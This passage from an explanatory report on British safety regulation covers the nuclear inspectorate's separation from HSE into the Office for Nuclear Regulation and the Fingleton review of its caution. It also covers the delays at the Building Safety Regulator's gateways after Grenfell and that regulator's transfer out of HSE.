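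Both industries still have more than one regulator. An offshore operator deals with both HSE and OPRED over the same accident. Rail companies now have one regulator for safety and economics, but ORR and HSE had to agree on the boundary between railways and ordinary workplaces, for example at some depots and building sites. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what the overlap costs in either industry, so the claim that merging regulators saves money is largely untested.

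Offshore regulation moved to HSE at about the same time as it gained a new law, a much larger budget and many more inspectors, and companies were already making changes after Piper Alpha. Nobody can say how the energy department would have done with the same law and money, or how safe the railways would be if HSE had kept regulating them.

Major disasters are also too rare to settle the question. If the old offshore system had stayed in place and produced a disaster like Piper Alpha once every 30 years on average, there would still have been about a 31% chance of no such disaster in the 35 years since HSE took over.

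## The nuclear inspectorate: from a part of HSE to an independent regulator

Railway inspectors left HSE because ministers wanted a single regulator to consider safety and cost together. Nuclear inspectors left eight years later, mainly because HSE could not recruit enough of them on civil service pay. They now work for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which can hold up reactor construction at each important stage until it is satisfied the work is safe.

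### Windscale and the first licences

In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for nuclear weapons caught fire at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, while its operators were heating the graphite core to release stored energy. The fire spread radioactive iodine over nearby farmland, and officials had milk from about 200 square miles poured away. The state-owned UK Atomic Energy Authority ran the site and checked its own safety.

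Parliament responded with a 1959 Act that barred companies from running a reactor without a licence. The new Nuclear Installations Inspectorate belonged to the Ministry of Power, which was also responsible for electricity supply. The Act exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, so it did not cover the site of the fire.

The licensing law now in force is the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which replaced the 1959 Act. The Institute for Government's explainer *Office for Nuclear Regulation*, which misdates the Act to 1968, counts 36 licensed sites in Great Britain. They include working and closed power stations, fuel factories and some defence sites.

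When the inspectorate joined HSE in 1975, it left the ministry in charge of energy. It kept its own chief inspector and its licensing powers, and gained the powers of the 1974 Act.

### How a site licence works

A company that wants to build or run a reactor must first get a site licence. Fingleton explains that ONR examines the company's technical ability and organisation, the site, and the company's arrangements for meeting the licence conditions. The company also needs planning permission, environmental permits and a ministerial decision that the benefits of that type of reactor outweigh the harm to health.

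A reactor designer can ask ONR and the environmental regulators to assess a design before anyone has chosen a site. This voluntary Generic Design Assessment lets the designer find problems while they are still cheap to fix. In 2025/26 ONR completed the second of three steps for two small modular reactors, one from GE Vernova Hitachi and one from Holtec.

Every licence has the same 36 standard conditions. Most require the licensee to make and follow "adequate arrangements" for one matter, such as training, maintenance, emergencies or changes to the plant. The licensee writes the procedures, and ONR judges whether they are adequate and whether staff follow them.

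The conditions also let ONR set hold points, stages at which the licensee must stop until ONR agrees that it may continue. For a new power station, these can come before pouring the first safety-related concrete, bringing fuel to the site, loading the fuel and starting the reactor. ONR's specialists assess the relevant part of the safety case each time. If they aren't satisfied, ONR can refuse consent, and the work cannot lawfully go ahead. Once the reactor is running, the licensee must shut it down periodically for inspection, and ONR can require its consent before the restart. ONR can also direct a licensee to shut down an operating plant.

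An inspector who serves a prohibition notice on a factory has to find the danger and justify stopping the work. At a hold point, the work has already stopped and the company has to make the case for continuing. Every day of delay costs the company money, so it has a strong reason to produce good evidence. It also has a reason to add precautions and paperwork that it thinks unnecessary if they might get a quicker answer.

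Hunterston B in Ayrshire shows how long a regulator can make an operator wait. In March 2018 the operator, EDF, shut down one of the station's two reactors to inspect the graphite core, and found more cracks than it had expected. ONR did not let the reactor restart until August 2020, and then for about six months of operation. The station closed in January 2022. During 2025/26 ONR permitted its transfer to Nuclear Restoration Services, the state-owned company that dismantles old nuclear sites, after confirming that all the fuel had been removed.

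### Too few inspectors for new reactors

Few people have the expertise to assess a cracked reactor core or a new reactor design. By the 2000s Britain had gone many years without starting a new nuclear power station, and fewer people were making careers in the industry. The UK government's *Energy Act*, a note on the law that created ONR, attributes a shortage of trained nuclear inspectors to this decline and to growing international competition, but gives no figure for the shortage.

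The shortage became urgent in January 2008, when a government white paper backed new nuclear power stations. The inspectorate would have to assess new designs while still supervising old reactors and the hazardous waste at Sellafield, the site that includes Windscale. HSE had to compete with companies for experienced nuclear engineers but stay within civil service pay limits.

The government asked Tim Stone, its adviser on nuclear finance, to review the regulatory system. Stone recommended that the nuclear regulator have its own governing body and more freedom over money and staffing. He also wanted the chief nuclear inspector to be its most senior leader.

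The separation took several years. In 2007 HSE had already taken over civil nuclear security and safeguards, the checks that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons. In February 2011 ministers announced that they would create an independent statutory regulator. Parliament had not yet legislated, so on 1 April HSE set up the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) as one of its own agencies. That October ONR took over regulation of the transport of radioactive material from the Department for Transport. Parliament passed the Energy Act in December 2013, and ONR became a public corporation on 1 April 2014.

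The Fukushima accident in March 2011 strengthened the argument for independence. That October, the chief nuclear inspector reported on its lessons for Britain and recommended that the new law create a regulator open enough to show that it was independent of anyone promoting or using nuclear energy. But ministers had announced ONR a month before the accident, and the staffing problem was already a sufficient reason to create it.

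| | Nuclear inspectorate in HSE | ONR since April 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Part of HSE; did some work for the energy secretary under written agreements | Regulates in its own right under the Energy Act 2013 |
| Pay | Civil service limits | Sets its own pay, aiming for the top quarter of the market for nuclear jobs |
| Funding | Charges to licensees, within HSE's finances | Charges to the industry, which cover about 95% of its costs; can borrow from its sponsor |
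| Leadership | Chief inspector within HSE | Own board; the chief nuclear inspector is responsible for regulatory decisions |
| Sponsor department | Work and pensions, through HSE | Work and pensions until 31 July 2026, then energy |

ONR's funding protects it from cuts in public spending but makes it harder to prepare for technologies and activities it does not yet regulate. It can charge the industry for research, international work and training only if they relate to what it already regulates, so it usually needs a grant to prepare for anything else. ONR obtained one from the Department for Work and Pensions for preparatory work with the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (ONR, 2026).

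### What independence achieved

The Energy Act required a review of how the new arrangements were working. *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), published by BEIS, then the business and energy department, found that ONR was meeting the Act's aims and needed no change to its form or functions. An independent reviewer led the review, with officials from BEIS and from ONR's sponsor. They interviewed more than 40 people outside ONR, who mostly respected its technical ability.

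ONR's clearest success is staffing. It had the equivalent of 320 full-time regulatory specialists in April 2015 and 402 in November 2021, an increase of about a quarter. Only about 20 of its roughly 650 staff left each year, and more than half of those were retiring. Frontline inspectors typically stayed for over 20 years. A 2017 pay study found that ONR paid its nuclear specialists 40% more than the median for the nuclear market.

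Higher pay was probably a large part of the reason, though the slow arrival of new power stations also gave ONR more time to recruit. Independence solved ONR's problem partly at HSE's expense. HSE and the Environment Agency needed some of the same skills, and BEIS heard that ONR's salaries made it harder for both to recruit and keep specialists. The Environment Agency won a better pay deal, but HSE was still bound by public sector pay rules, and the pay gap for its radiation specialists and ordinary safety inspectors reached 37%.

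After leaving HSE, ONR also had to replace everything that HSE had provided. It started with a few borrowed HSE staff to run finance, personnel and communications, and had little or no capacity of its own in computing, procurement or risk management. Its administrative and support staff then grew from 181 to 230. BEIS advised the government to give any future independent body enough resources from the start.

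The reviewers also had smaller criticisms. Teams dealing with safety, security and other matters sometimes worked in isolation, and board papers could be too long and repetitive. ONR had to apply for individual export licences to share certain nuclear information abroad, which usually took about six months and could delay its assessments.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, organised peer reviews of the British system by foreign regulators in 2009 and 2013. The 2013 team found progress since 2009, but both reviews took place before ONR left HSE, so neither could judge its performance as an independent body. BEIS reports that a 2019 team assessed ONR's independence favourably. That team was more worried about HSE, which still regulates radiation in hospitals and factories and was short of specialists.

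### The charge of excessive caution

Three years after this favourable review, Fingleton reported that British nuclear regulation needed a "radical reset". Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had set up Fingleton's taskforce in 2025 to find ways to build civil and military nuclear projects faster and more cheaply. It published 47 recommendations that November. Fingleton agreed that the industry had an excellent safety record and that people trusted its regulators. But he argued that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and that regulation was central to the problem.

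His most specific complaint concerned radiation doses. ONR has a target for the extra dose that a site's normal operation gives anyone living nearby. The target combines HSE's threshold for a broadly acceptable risk, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death a year, with the standard assumption that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by 5% for each sievert. (A sievert is a very large dose, so regulators usually work in thousandths, or millisieverts.) The calculation is:

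1 in 1,000,000 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, or 135 times the target, mostly from natural sources and medical treatment. One transatlantic flight gives about 0.08 millisieverts. The legal limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert a year, and international guidance recommends planning for no more than 0.3 from a single source.

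These comparisons, which make the target look absurd, need some care. People cannot avoid most natural radiation, and they accept medical doses for their own benefit, whereas a power station imposes its dose on its neighbours. The international figure is also a ceiling for planning, while ONR's target marks the point below which its inspectors should stop looking for improvements. On the standard assumption, 0.3 millisieverts a year carries a risk of about 1 in 67,000. That is 15 times the broadly acceptable level, so inspectors would still look for reasonably practicable improvements.

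Some scientists think the standard assumption overstates the danger of very small doses, but Fingleton acknowledged that most radiation protection specialists still support it as the best basis for policy. His stronger point was that companies and inspectors often kept pushing doses down even though an operator may lawfully stop above the 0.02 millisievert target if the cost of further cuts would be grossly disproportionate.

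Fingleton blamed the industry as well as the regulators. One company told the taskforce that it had rejected a modular way of building that could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would object, but the regulator said nobody had asked. Companies rarely challenged inspectors' decisions, and many faced little competition to make them care about the cost. A shortage of experienced people added to the caution, because staff who are unsure of their judgement tend to choose the safer answer.

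### Several regulators for one site

Fingleton's other main criticism was that too many bodies could delay the same project and no one could settle their disagreements. A civil nuclear project may deal with up to six regulators and a defence project with up to eight, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), a legal analysis of the planned reforms. ONR regulates safety, the environment agencies regulate discharges and waste, and HSE still licenses work with asbestos. At some defence sites, operators also answer to the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, a team in the Ministry of Defence with no legal powers of its own.

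Fingleton gave the example of a closed reactor at Winfrith in Dorset. Contractors had to remove asbestos before anyone could dismantle the core, and planned the work with ONR and HSE's asbestos experts. After four years, the approved plan was withdrawn because of a change in regulators. Nuclear Restoration Services had to get an asbestos licence even though its contractor already had one. The second licence did not change how the work was done. The job took a year longer and cost about £8.5 million more.

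Until 2014 the nuclear inspectors and the asbestos experts would all have worked for HSE, so a single chief executive could have settled the matter, though HSE's inspectorates did not always work closely together. The Winfrith case suggests that independence gives a specialist regulator more freedom but makes coordination harder, particularly over hazards that are common in other industries.

Regulators can also work well together without a change in the law. At Sellafield, senior people from ONR, the Environment Agency, the site company and three government bodies have met every quarter since 2014 to remove obstacles to the clean-up. Fingleton credited the group with speeding up the removal of old fuel from a storage pond. But he found that similar groups at other sites had done less well, possibly because their work was less urgent.

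### The case against the review

Fingleton's evidence is hard to check because the taskforce left out references for its case studies and for what organisations had told it, so that people would speak openly. Readers therefore cannot see the regulators' side of most of the disputes. The taskforce also took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given.

Fingleton also did not separate the cost of regulation from other reasons why British reactors are expensive. The UK government pointed out in its response that 22 years passed between Sizewell B starting up in 1995 and work beginning on the next station, Hinkley Point C in Somerset. Lighter regulation would not have kept skilled workers employed during that gap. They retired or moved away, and the industry had to rebuild its supply chain.

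Environmental critics question whether the reforms would protect wildlife. Hinkley Point C's best-known safeguard is a row of underwater loudspeakers to keep fish away from its cooling-water intakes. *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* (Carbonez, 2026) reports that Fingleton's review estimated the loudspeakers would save between about 100 and 528 twaite shad, 18 allis shad and fewer than one salmon a year, along with a few other fish. EDF's cost of more than $926 million covers three different protections, so dividing the full amount by the number of fish the loudspeakers save would overstate the cost per fish.

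Fingleton proposed letting developers pay a large sum into a nature fund before starting work, instead of studying and reducing the harm at each site. The money might do more good elsewhere, but without a study nobody would know how much damage the payment was meant to offset. The government has been more cautious, saying it would improve how regulators apply the existing habitat rules and explore nature plans designed for nuclear projects.

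It is also replacing environmental impact assessments with a new system, and both sides have concerns about the change. The Office for Environmental Protection, England's environmental watchdog, warned in 2023 that replacing an established system could create new risks. Fingleton thought the new system might be no better, or even worse.

Fingleton proposes replacing the test of gross disproportion with a broader test of proportionality. 39 Essex Chambers expects that this change could affect every high-hazard industry, although the government's promised definition is only for nuclear employers.

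### What has changed so far

Two days after the review, Starmer sent the industry and its regulators a "strategic steer". *Fingleton Review Comment*, by the think tank Policy Exchange, quotes a passage calling for regulators to be "active enablers of progress" while keeping their individual decisions independent. In March 2026 the government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations and promised to carry them out by the end of 2027, if Parliament had time to pass the necessary laws.

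The largest structural change would be a Commission for Nuclear Regulation. Fingleton proposed that the commission have five full-time members, led by ONR's chief nuclear inspector, and that it settle disputes between regulators and take the most important or unusual decisions. ONR would still make everyday decisions about existing sites, including enforcement. A deputy would preside when the chief nuclear inspector had a conflict of interest, as in a dispute between ONR and the Environment Agency. 39 Essex Chambers reports that the government expects the commission to be fully working by summer 2028.

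The commission needs an Act of Parliament. The King's Speech in May 2026 promised a Nuclear Regulation Bill, but when an MP asked about it, the energy minister said only that it would come when parliamentary time allowed (Shanks, 2026, *Nuclear Power*). The government also plans to merge the defence nuclear regulator into ONR and to require ONR to consider national security, climate and economic growth.

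For now, ONR is the default lead regulator on large projects that involve several regulators, according to its *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026). The developer has one point of contact, and ONR tries to get the other regulators to settle their differences. Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026) reports that six regulatory bodies have joined the arrangement. Their leaders first met early in 2026 and chose some priority projects. ONR has no power to overrule the other regulators, so a serious disagreement could still stop a project.

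The regulators reported to the chancellor in September. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) lists ONR's new forum for industry chief executives, its work on approving fleets of similar reactors and its review of its own procedures. The Environment Agency has put its nuclear work under one leader, and warned that finding enough nuclear experts would be critical to carrying out the reforms alongside its existing duties. Reorganising regulators is unlikely to save much time if they still compete for the same small group of specialists.

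Progress has been slower than ministers promised. Wangmo reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, judged that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant headway by the end of September. Many of the others depend on the bill. The promised clarification of how much risk is acceptable was more than 90 days late. What regulators have finished so far is mostly meetings, plans and guidance, and it is too early to tell whether any reactor will be built sooner.

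### A new sponsor

On 2 July 2026 Starmer announced that the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero would replace the Department for Work and Pensions as ONR's sponsor from 1 August. In the statement, in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), he argued that the energy department leads on civil nuclear policy and would be best placed to ensure regulation was proportionate and suited to Britain's long-term nuclear ambitions.

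Fingleton had considered this change and decided not to recommend it. Many people told him that the work and pensions department was an odd sponsor because it had no policy interest in nuclear regulation, and that this weakened ONR's accountability. Others valued the link with HSE and its experience of other dangerous industries, or feared that ONR would be less independent under a department that promotes nuclear power.

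Until then the government had considered it an advantage that the sponsor had no stake in nuclear power. BEIS wrote in 2022 that the arrangement reinforced ONR's independence and that nobody involved wanted to change it. ONR felt strongly that the arrangement was fundamental. When the sponsor changed, ONR (2026) said only that its legal powers and way of regulating would stay the same, and that it looked forward to working with its new sponsor.

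The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which Britain has signed, requires an effective separation between a country's nuclear regulator and any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. At the time of the Fukushima accident, Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan later replaced that regulator with an independent commission. ONR is much further from ministers than Japan's old regulator was, because it has its own legal powers and no minister is responsible for its regulatory decisions.

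The sponsoring department still has influence over ONR. Previously, the work and pensions department appointed ONR's non-executive board members and approved some of its strategies, its borrowing and its codes of practice, according to ONR. ONR's *Working with government* confirms that the energy department has taken over board appointments and grants. The grants matter less because industry pays for about 95% of ONR's work. Appointments could matter more, since a minister who wants faster approvals can, without interfering in any particular decision, choose board members who agree. The minister can also change quickly. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July, appointed Miatta Fahnbulleh as energy secretary less than two weeks before the transfer. Evison (2026), in *New Energy Secretary as Alexander stays at transport*, reports that Fahnbulleh had earlier been a junior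 minister in the energy department.

Before Piper Alpha, the energy department had a similar conflict, and Lord Cullen found no evidence that it had put production before safety. A department that promotes an industry does not necessarily weaken its regulator, and one that understands nuclear power may be quicker to notice if ONR lacks money or staff. But ONR is under pressure from several directions, because the government also wants to give it a duty to consider growth and has asked it to enable progress. The government is also the largest shareholder in Sizewell C, the power station under construction in Suffolk. If ONR's inspectors refuse consent at one of the project's hold points, the delay will cost the government money, and the department that appoints ONR's board will have to explain it to Parliament.

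## The Building Safety Regulator: a new regulator started inside HSE and then removed

HSE had to build the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) from nothing, whereas the nuclear inspectorate was already about 15 years old when HSE took it in. BSR approves the design and construction of tall residential buildings in England and checks how their owners manage them. Less than two years after BSR began approving building work, ministers announced that it would leave HSE. By then many applicants were waiting most of a year for decisions that were legally due within 8 or 12 weeks.

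### Grenfell and the Hackitt review

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding and insulation, killing 72 people. In Hansard's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026), the chair of the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee recalled that the public inquiry had found the rules for the construction industry too complex and fragmented. Builders could often choose who checked their work, which gave the checkers a commercial reason to be lenient.

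The government asked Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, to review the building regulations. According to the Building Safety Regulator, her review found ignorance of the rules, indifference to the quality and safety of homes, confusion about who was responsible for what, and weak enforcement.

Hackitt's remedy came from the industries that HSE already regulated. A serious fire in a tall building is rare but can kill many people, and the risk depends on how different companies design, build, alter and maintain the building over decades. Hackitt wanted one identifiable person to be responsible at each stage, and a safety case for every occupied tall building. She also wanted a "hard stop" to prevent developers from starting construction until they had worked out their designs in detail.

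In January 2020 the government announced that HSE would host the new regulator. HSE was probably the natural choice because it had assessed safety cases for decades and did not depend on developers for business. It also had lawyers, finance staff and computer systems that a new body could use. But HSE had never run building control, the checking of designs and finished work against the building regulations. Councils and private firms employed the people who did that work.

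### Three gateways

The Building Safety Act 2022 covers "higher-risk" buildings. Building Safety Regulator (2025) defines these as buildings with at least seven storeys, or at least 18 metres high, that contain two or more homes or are a hospital or care home. Projects have to pass three approval points, called gateways:

| Gateway | Stage | What the regulator does | Started |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Planning | Advises the council on fire safety; the council decides | August 2021 |
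| Two | Before construction | Approves or rejects the design, within 12 weeks for a new building or 8 for work on an existing one | October 2023 |
| Three | Before occupation | Checks the finished work; nobody may move into a new block without its certificate | October 2023 |

The Act left the technical standards for structure and fire safety largely unchanged. Under the old system, a developer could start work while waiting for the plans to be approved, and still can on lower buildings. For taller buildings, the developer must now prove at gateway two that the design meets the standards before starting work.

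Gateway one has gone fairly well. HSE objected to 57% of planning applications in 2022, 35% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. Developers learned to think about fire earlier, but the government also changed its guidance so that tall blocks should have at least two staircases. Most of HSE's early objections had concerned designs with only one staircase, so the clearer standard probably caused much of the improvement.

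### One application at gateway two

The developer Quintain planned to build 487 homes in Wembley, north-west London. By the end of June 2025 it had been waiting more than a year for approval, according to the journalist Joey Gardiner.

BSR first checks that an application like Quintain's contains the documents the law requires, including a fire strategy and a declaration that the designers are competent. In 2024 this check alone could take 16 or 17 weeks, though BSR later cut it to a few days. BSR then forms a multidisciplinary team, in which one of its own officials leads a registered building inspector, a fire safety specialist and usually a structural engineer. The specialists mostly worked for councils, fire services or private firms and had other cases, so a team took five or six weeks to start work.

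The first assessment needed about 40 hours of a specialist's time but sometimes took more than eight weeks to come back. The team then usually asked for more information. The developer might need two or three weeks to reply, and the team another two or three to consider the answer. BSR often repeated this exchange several times.

These steps account for most of the delay. One week for the first check, six to form a team and eight for the assessment add up to 15 weeks, so an application could miss the 12-week deadline before anyone asked the developer a question. Three rounds of questions, at four to six weeks each, would bring the total to between 27 and 33 weeks. The official average in summer 2025 was 36 weeks, according to The Developer's *Building Safety Regulator delays challenging frustrating and costly* (2025).

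Matt Voyce, Quintain's head of construction, told Gardiner that the company had spent months asking for a timetable and a proper discussion. After BSR's leadership changed that summer, the regulator got in touch, and engineers from both sides met and quickly settled the outstanding problems. Quintain had its approval by 25 September. This is only the developer's account, so it is hard to know how much weaknesses in the design contributed to the delay.

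The wait could itself put people in danger. Inside Housing's *Why are hundreds of existing buildings stuck waiting for approval to make* describes a block where cladding panels had already fallen off. The owner had put up platforms to catch any more that fell, but had been waiting 11 months for permission to repair the wall.

### Why decisions took so long

BSR's managers put much of the blame on applicants. Philip White, who led BSR until August 2025, and Chris Griffin-McTiernan, its deputy director of operations, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that 40% of applications failed the first check because basic documents were missing, and that BSR rejected another 30% after a full assessment (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). One applicant wrote that the building complied with the regulations and that this was all BSR needed to know. Some had not shown how they would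 prevent the building from collapsing, and others submitted computer models in which the ventilation pumped smoke into the fire exits.

White argued that BSR could have met its deadlines far more often by rejecting such applications at once. It went back to applicants instead, because a rejection would have left residents living behind dangerous cladding for longer.

But the instructions may also be at fault when 40% of applicants, many of them large companies, fail a check for missing documents. The Lords committee concluded that BSR had "not given clear enough guidance" on how to demonstrate safety (Housing Today, *House of Lords inquiry finds ‘ageing workforce of building inspectors struggling to*). The detailed regulations had arrived about a year later than planned, which delayed BSR's guidance. In 2024 BSR also said it would not tell applicants how to comply or advise them before they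 applied.

BSR put its own official between the specialists and the design team because the Grenfell inquiry had criticised building inspectors for behaving like the developers' consultants. This protected the specialists' independence, but a question that two engineers could have settled by telephone might take weeks. G15, a group of London housing associations, also complained that BSR treated similar applications differently. White replied that BSR had asked developers for examples and received very few.

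A shortage of specialists made all of this worse. Only about 600 building inspectors had the class 3 qualification that BSR required for tall buildings. The new regime had increased demand for inspectors while reducing their supply, because BSR also regulates inspectors and requires them to pass competence tests. About 30% failed at the first attempt, and others left the profession rather than take the tests. BSR could have attracted more inspectors with higher pay, but many would have come from the councils that check ordinary houses.

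The team model made poor use of the available specialists. BSR had expected outside organisations to do more than three-quarters of the work on each application, but its own staff did most of it. It also sent small jobs through the same system, and the Lords committee found that scarce specialists were assessing bathroom renovations. White and Griffin-McTiernan both told the committee that the model was not working.

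BSR's charges added to the problem. It bills applicants for the exact time it spends on each application, at an hourly rate that includes overheads. Its original business case assumed that operational staff would spend 79% of their time on chargeable work, which left little for training or for answering applicants' questions about progress. The government later lowered the figure to 60%. Some developers offered to pay more for a faster decision, but White was not convinced that this would help, and a higher fee would not have increased the number of inspectors.

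BSR was also unlucky in 2024, when two private building control companies stopped overseeing tall buildings and 50 part-built or nearly finished projects passed to BSR without their records. In one completed block, a fire engineer from the London Fire Brigade found several failures in the fire safety systems, and BSR kept residents out until the developer fixed them.

The team model explains the delays better than the other causes do, because it slowed down good applications as well as bad ones. BSR still decided good applications faster. It decided one application for a cladding repair in just under nine weeks, against a limit of eight, because the applicant had supplied everything at the start.

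### Buildings that people already live in

BSR also regulates tall buildings after people have moved in. The owner or manager, called the principal accountable person, must register the building, write a safety case report and involve residents in safety decisions. BSR then calls buildings in for assessment, starting with the tallest and those with particular dangers, and issues a building assessment certificate if the principal accountable person is meeting these duties.

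According to HSE's annual report for 2024/25, about 12,500 occupied buildings were under this regime. Owners and builders must report fire or structural problems that could kill or seriously injure people, and BSR received 1,178 of these mandatory occurrence reports that year. It made only 26 decisions on certificates, eight of them refusals.

The refusal rate then rose sharply. By 29 August 2025 the Building Safety Regulator had decided 346 applications and refused 268, or 77%. Some owners had not properly assessed the risks to their buildings, and a few had not considered structural failure. A refusal means that the owner has not shown how they are controlling the danger, not that the building is about to burn or collapse. Hackitt had wanted owners to provide this evidence, and the refusals support the case for asking them for it.

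BSR intended to assess every building within five years, which would take about 2,600 decisions a year. It made about 320 in the five months to the end of August 2025, less than a third of the necessary pace.

BSR can serve notices and prosecute, but it cannot order people to leave a dangerous building. If it finds that a landlord with 300 blocks has never assessed their structure, it has to deal with the blocks one by one. White wanted BSR to be able to serve a notice on the whole organisation, as HSE can on an employer.

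Residents often bear the cost. BSR had expected residents to manage about 10% of registered buildings, but the true share was nearly 25%. These residents have the same duties as a large property company and pay the same charges. White thought a safety case should be mostly a one-off expense, and suspected that some managing agents were using building safety as an excuse to charge leaseholders more every year.

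### The reforms of June 2025

On 30 June 2025 the government announced that it would move BSR out of HSE and give it new leaders and more money. Andy Roe, a former head of the London Fire Brigade, became chair, and Charlie Pugsley, another former fire officer, became chief executive. Both had been at the Grenfell fire.

The main operational change was the innovation unit, which opened on 4 August 2025 to assess new buildings. It brings inspectors and engineers into BSR's own teams, which avoids the six weeks needed to assemble a team and lets staff speak directly to the designers. The unit aimed to decide within 13 weeks, one week over the legal limit. BSR also gave large developers account managers, sent batches of cladding applications to private firms such as Arup, and let some less qualified inspectors handle simpler work. It approved more projects on condition that the developer settled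 minor details later.

BSR still depends heavily on outsiders. By June 2026, 493 people from other organisations had worked on its applications, and only 64 of them belonged to its integrated teams (Building Safety Regulator, 2026).

The legal transfer came later, on 27 January 2026, when BSR became a separate public body sponsored by the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *BSR becomes standalone body in landmark step towards single construction regulator* (2026). Its functions and powers stayed the same, and its staff and services moved over in stages.

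Ministers presented the transfer as the first step towards a single construction regulator, which the Grenfell inquiry had recommended. The Lords committee supported that aim but said further reorganisation should wait until BSR was meeting its statutory deadlines. In December 2025 Lord Young, a Conservative peer, asked why the government was going ahead with the January transfer anyway. The minister, Baroness Taylor, answered that the move would make BSR more accountable and cause little disruption (Hansard, *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)*, 2025).

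The UK government planned to respond to its consultation on the single regulator in the last three months of 2026, introduce legislation between 2027 and 2029, and set up the regulator in 2028 or 2029. It would also regulate construction products, which now have their own regulator. White supported the idea but saw a possible tension if one body both approved a product and judged the buildings that used it.

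Meanwhile, the government is trying to reduce the number of small jobs that need BSR's approval. Dixon (2026), in *Building Safety*, announced a consultation on telecoms equipment and promised others on fire doors and minor work inside flats. These changes could save specialists a lot of time, since internal refurbishments made up 54% of gateway two decisions in autumn 2026.

### Decisions and delays since 2023

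BSR received few applications in its first six months, because many developers had hurried to apply under the old rules. Applications surged in early 2024. That autumn BSR was making about 50 decisions a month, and it began recruiting more staff. In August 2025 it made 209 decisions, a record at the time.

The figures cover all types of gateway two application, except in the column on new buildings. The earliest figures come from BCIS, which publishes construction cost data. The November 2025 figures come from Howard Kennedy's *The BSR unacceptable delays or are matters improving*, the August 2026 figures from Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026), and the early October figures from BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026). The rest come from BSR, most recently its *Building control approval application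 data* (2026).

| Period | Decisions | Rejected | Median wait for approval, new buildings | Applications waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 257 | – | – | 1,019 |
| To 24 November 2025 | – | 27% | – | – |
| 12 weeks to 29 March 2026 | 284 | 33% | – | – |
| 12 weeks to 28 June 2026 | 359 | About 23% | 22 weeks | 1,505 |
| 12 weeks to 1 August 2026 | – | 18% | 22 weeks | – |
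| 12 weeks to 5 October 2026 | 378 | – | – | 1,706 |
| 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | 403 | 8% | 20 weeks | At least 1,591 |

Approvals for new buildings have improved most. By August 2026 the median wait had roughly halved from 43 weeks a year earlier, and the approval rate had risen from 39% to 91%. For cladding repairs, BSR approved 32% of applications in November 2025, and decisions took 44 weeks. A year later it was approving 93%, with a median time of 32 weeks. Decisions on both types of project still take much longer than the law allows.

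The falling rejection rate looks better than it should because it leaves out applications that BSR returned as incomplete or that applicants withdrew. In the 12 weeks to 28 June 2026, there were 328 of these, about 280 approvals and about 80 rejections, so only about 40% of the applications that ended in that period were approved. Most of those not approved were for internal refurbishments.

The number of applications waiting has also grown since early 2025. Part of the increase in autumn 2026 came from developers trying to avoid a new building safety levy, which took effect on 1 October. Developers submitted 17 applications in July, 64 in September and six in October.

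The rise in approvals also weakens the argument that poor applications were the main cause of delay. Approvals probably rose because developers had learned what BSR wanted and BSR had begun helping them correct mistakes before it made a decision. Developers are unlikely to have become competent at designing tall buildings within a year. BSR may also now accept weaker evidence, which the approval figures alone cannot rule out.

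### What HSE gave BSR and what it cost

HSE got a complicated regulator running quickly. By September 2025 BSR had nearly 400 people working in it or supporting it from elsewhere in HSE, and had registered about 13,000 buildings and 4,200 building inspectors. HSE supplied BSR's legal, financial and digital services. The new body or its ministry must now replace them, as ONR had to do when it left HSE.

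HSE had less to offer on the main job, gateway two, which needed building inspectors and fire engineers whom HSE did not employ. Putting the regulator inside HSE therefore did little to relieve the shortage of both. When HSE took over offshore oil safety, by contrast, its specialists already understood fires and explosions from their work on chemical plants.

Many developers thought HSE was the wrong host because it had no responsibility for building homes. Voyce told Gardiner that BSR had looked for reasons to refuse applications instead of ways to approve them. White denied that HSE's culture was to blame and pointed to its long record of working with the construction industry. But he accepted that the pendulum "may have swung a bit too far" in how much BSR expected developers to settle before construction.

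Much of the improvement came before BSR legally left HSE. Monthly decisions had quadrupled by August 2025, mainly because of staff HSE had decided to recruit a year earlier. The innovation unit opened almost six months before the transfer. The number of new-build applications left over from the old team model fell from 91 on 1 October 2025 to three by 25 February 2026, four weeks after the transfer, according to Building Safety Regulator (2026).

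Most of the improvement in cladding repairs came after the transfer and followed a plan BSR introduced in April 2026. The overall rejection rate also fell after March. But BSR's output has not clearly risen since it left HSE. It made about 34 decisions a week in autumn 2026, roughly the rate at which it was closing cases a year earlier.

The new leaders, extra money and in-house teams therefore seem to have mattered more than the change of legal status. HSE might have achieved the same results with those resources, although the decision to remove BSR from HSE brought in the new leaders.

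BSR's new sponsor ministry is also responsible for the government's target of 1.5 million new homes, so it has a strong interest in faster approvals. That could make it quicker to notice delays, but it could also put pressure on BSR to approve doubtful designs. The best check will come at gateway three, when inspectors compare the finished buildings with the approved designs. By November 2026, no new building that had passed gateway two had reached gateway three.

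## What the cuts after 2010 did to inspections and expertise

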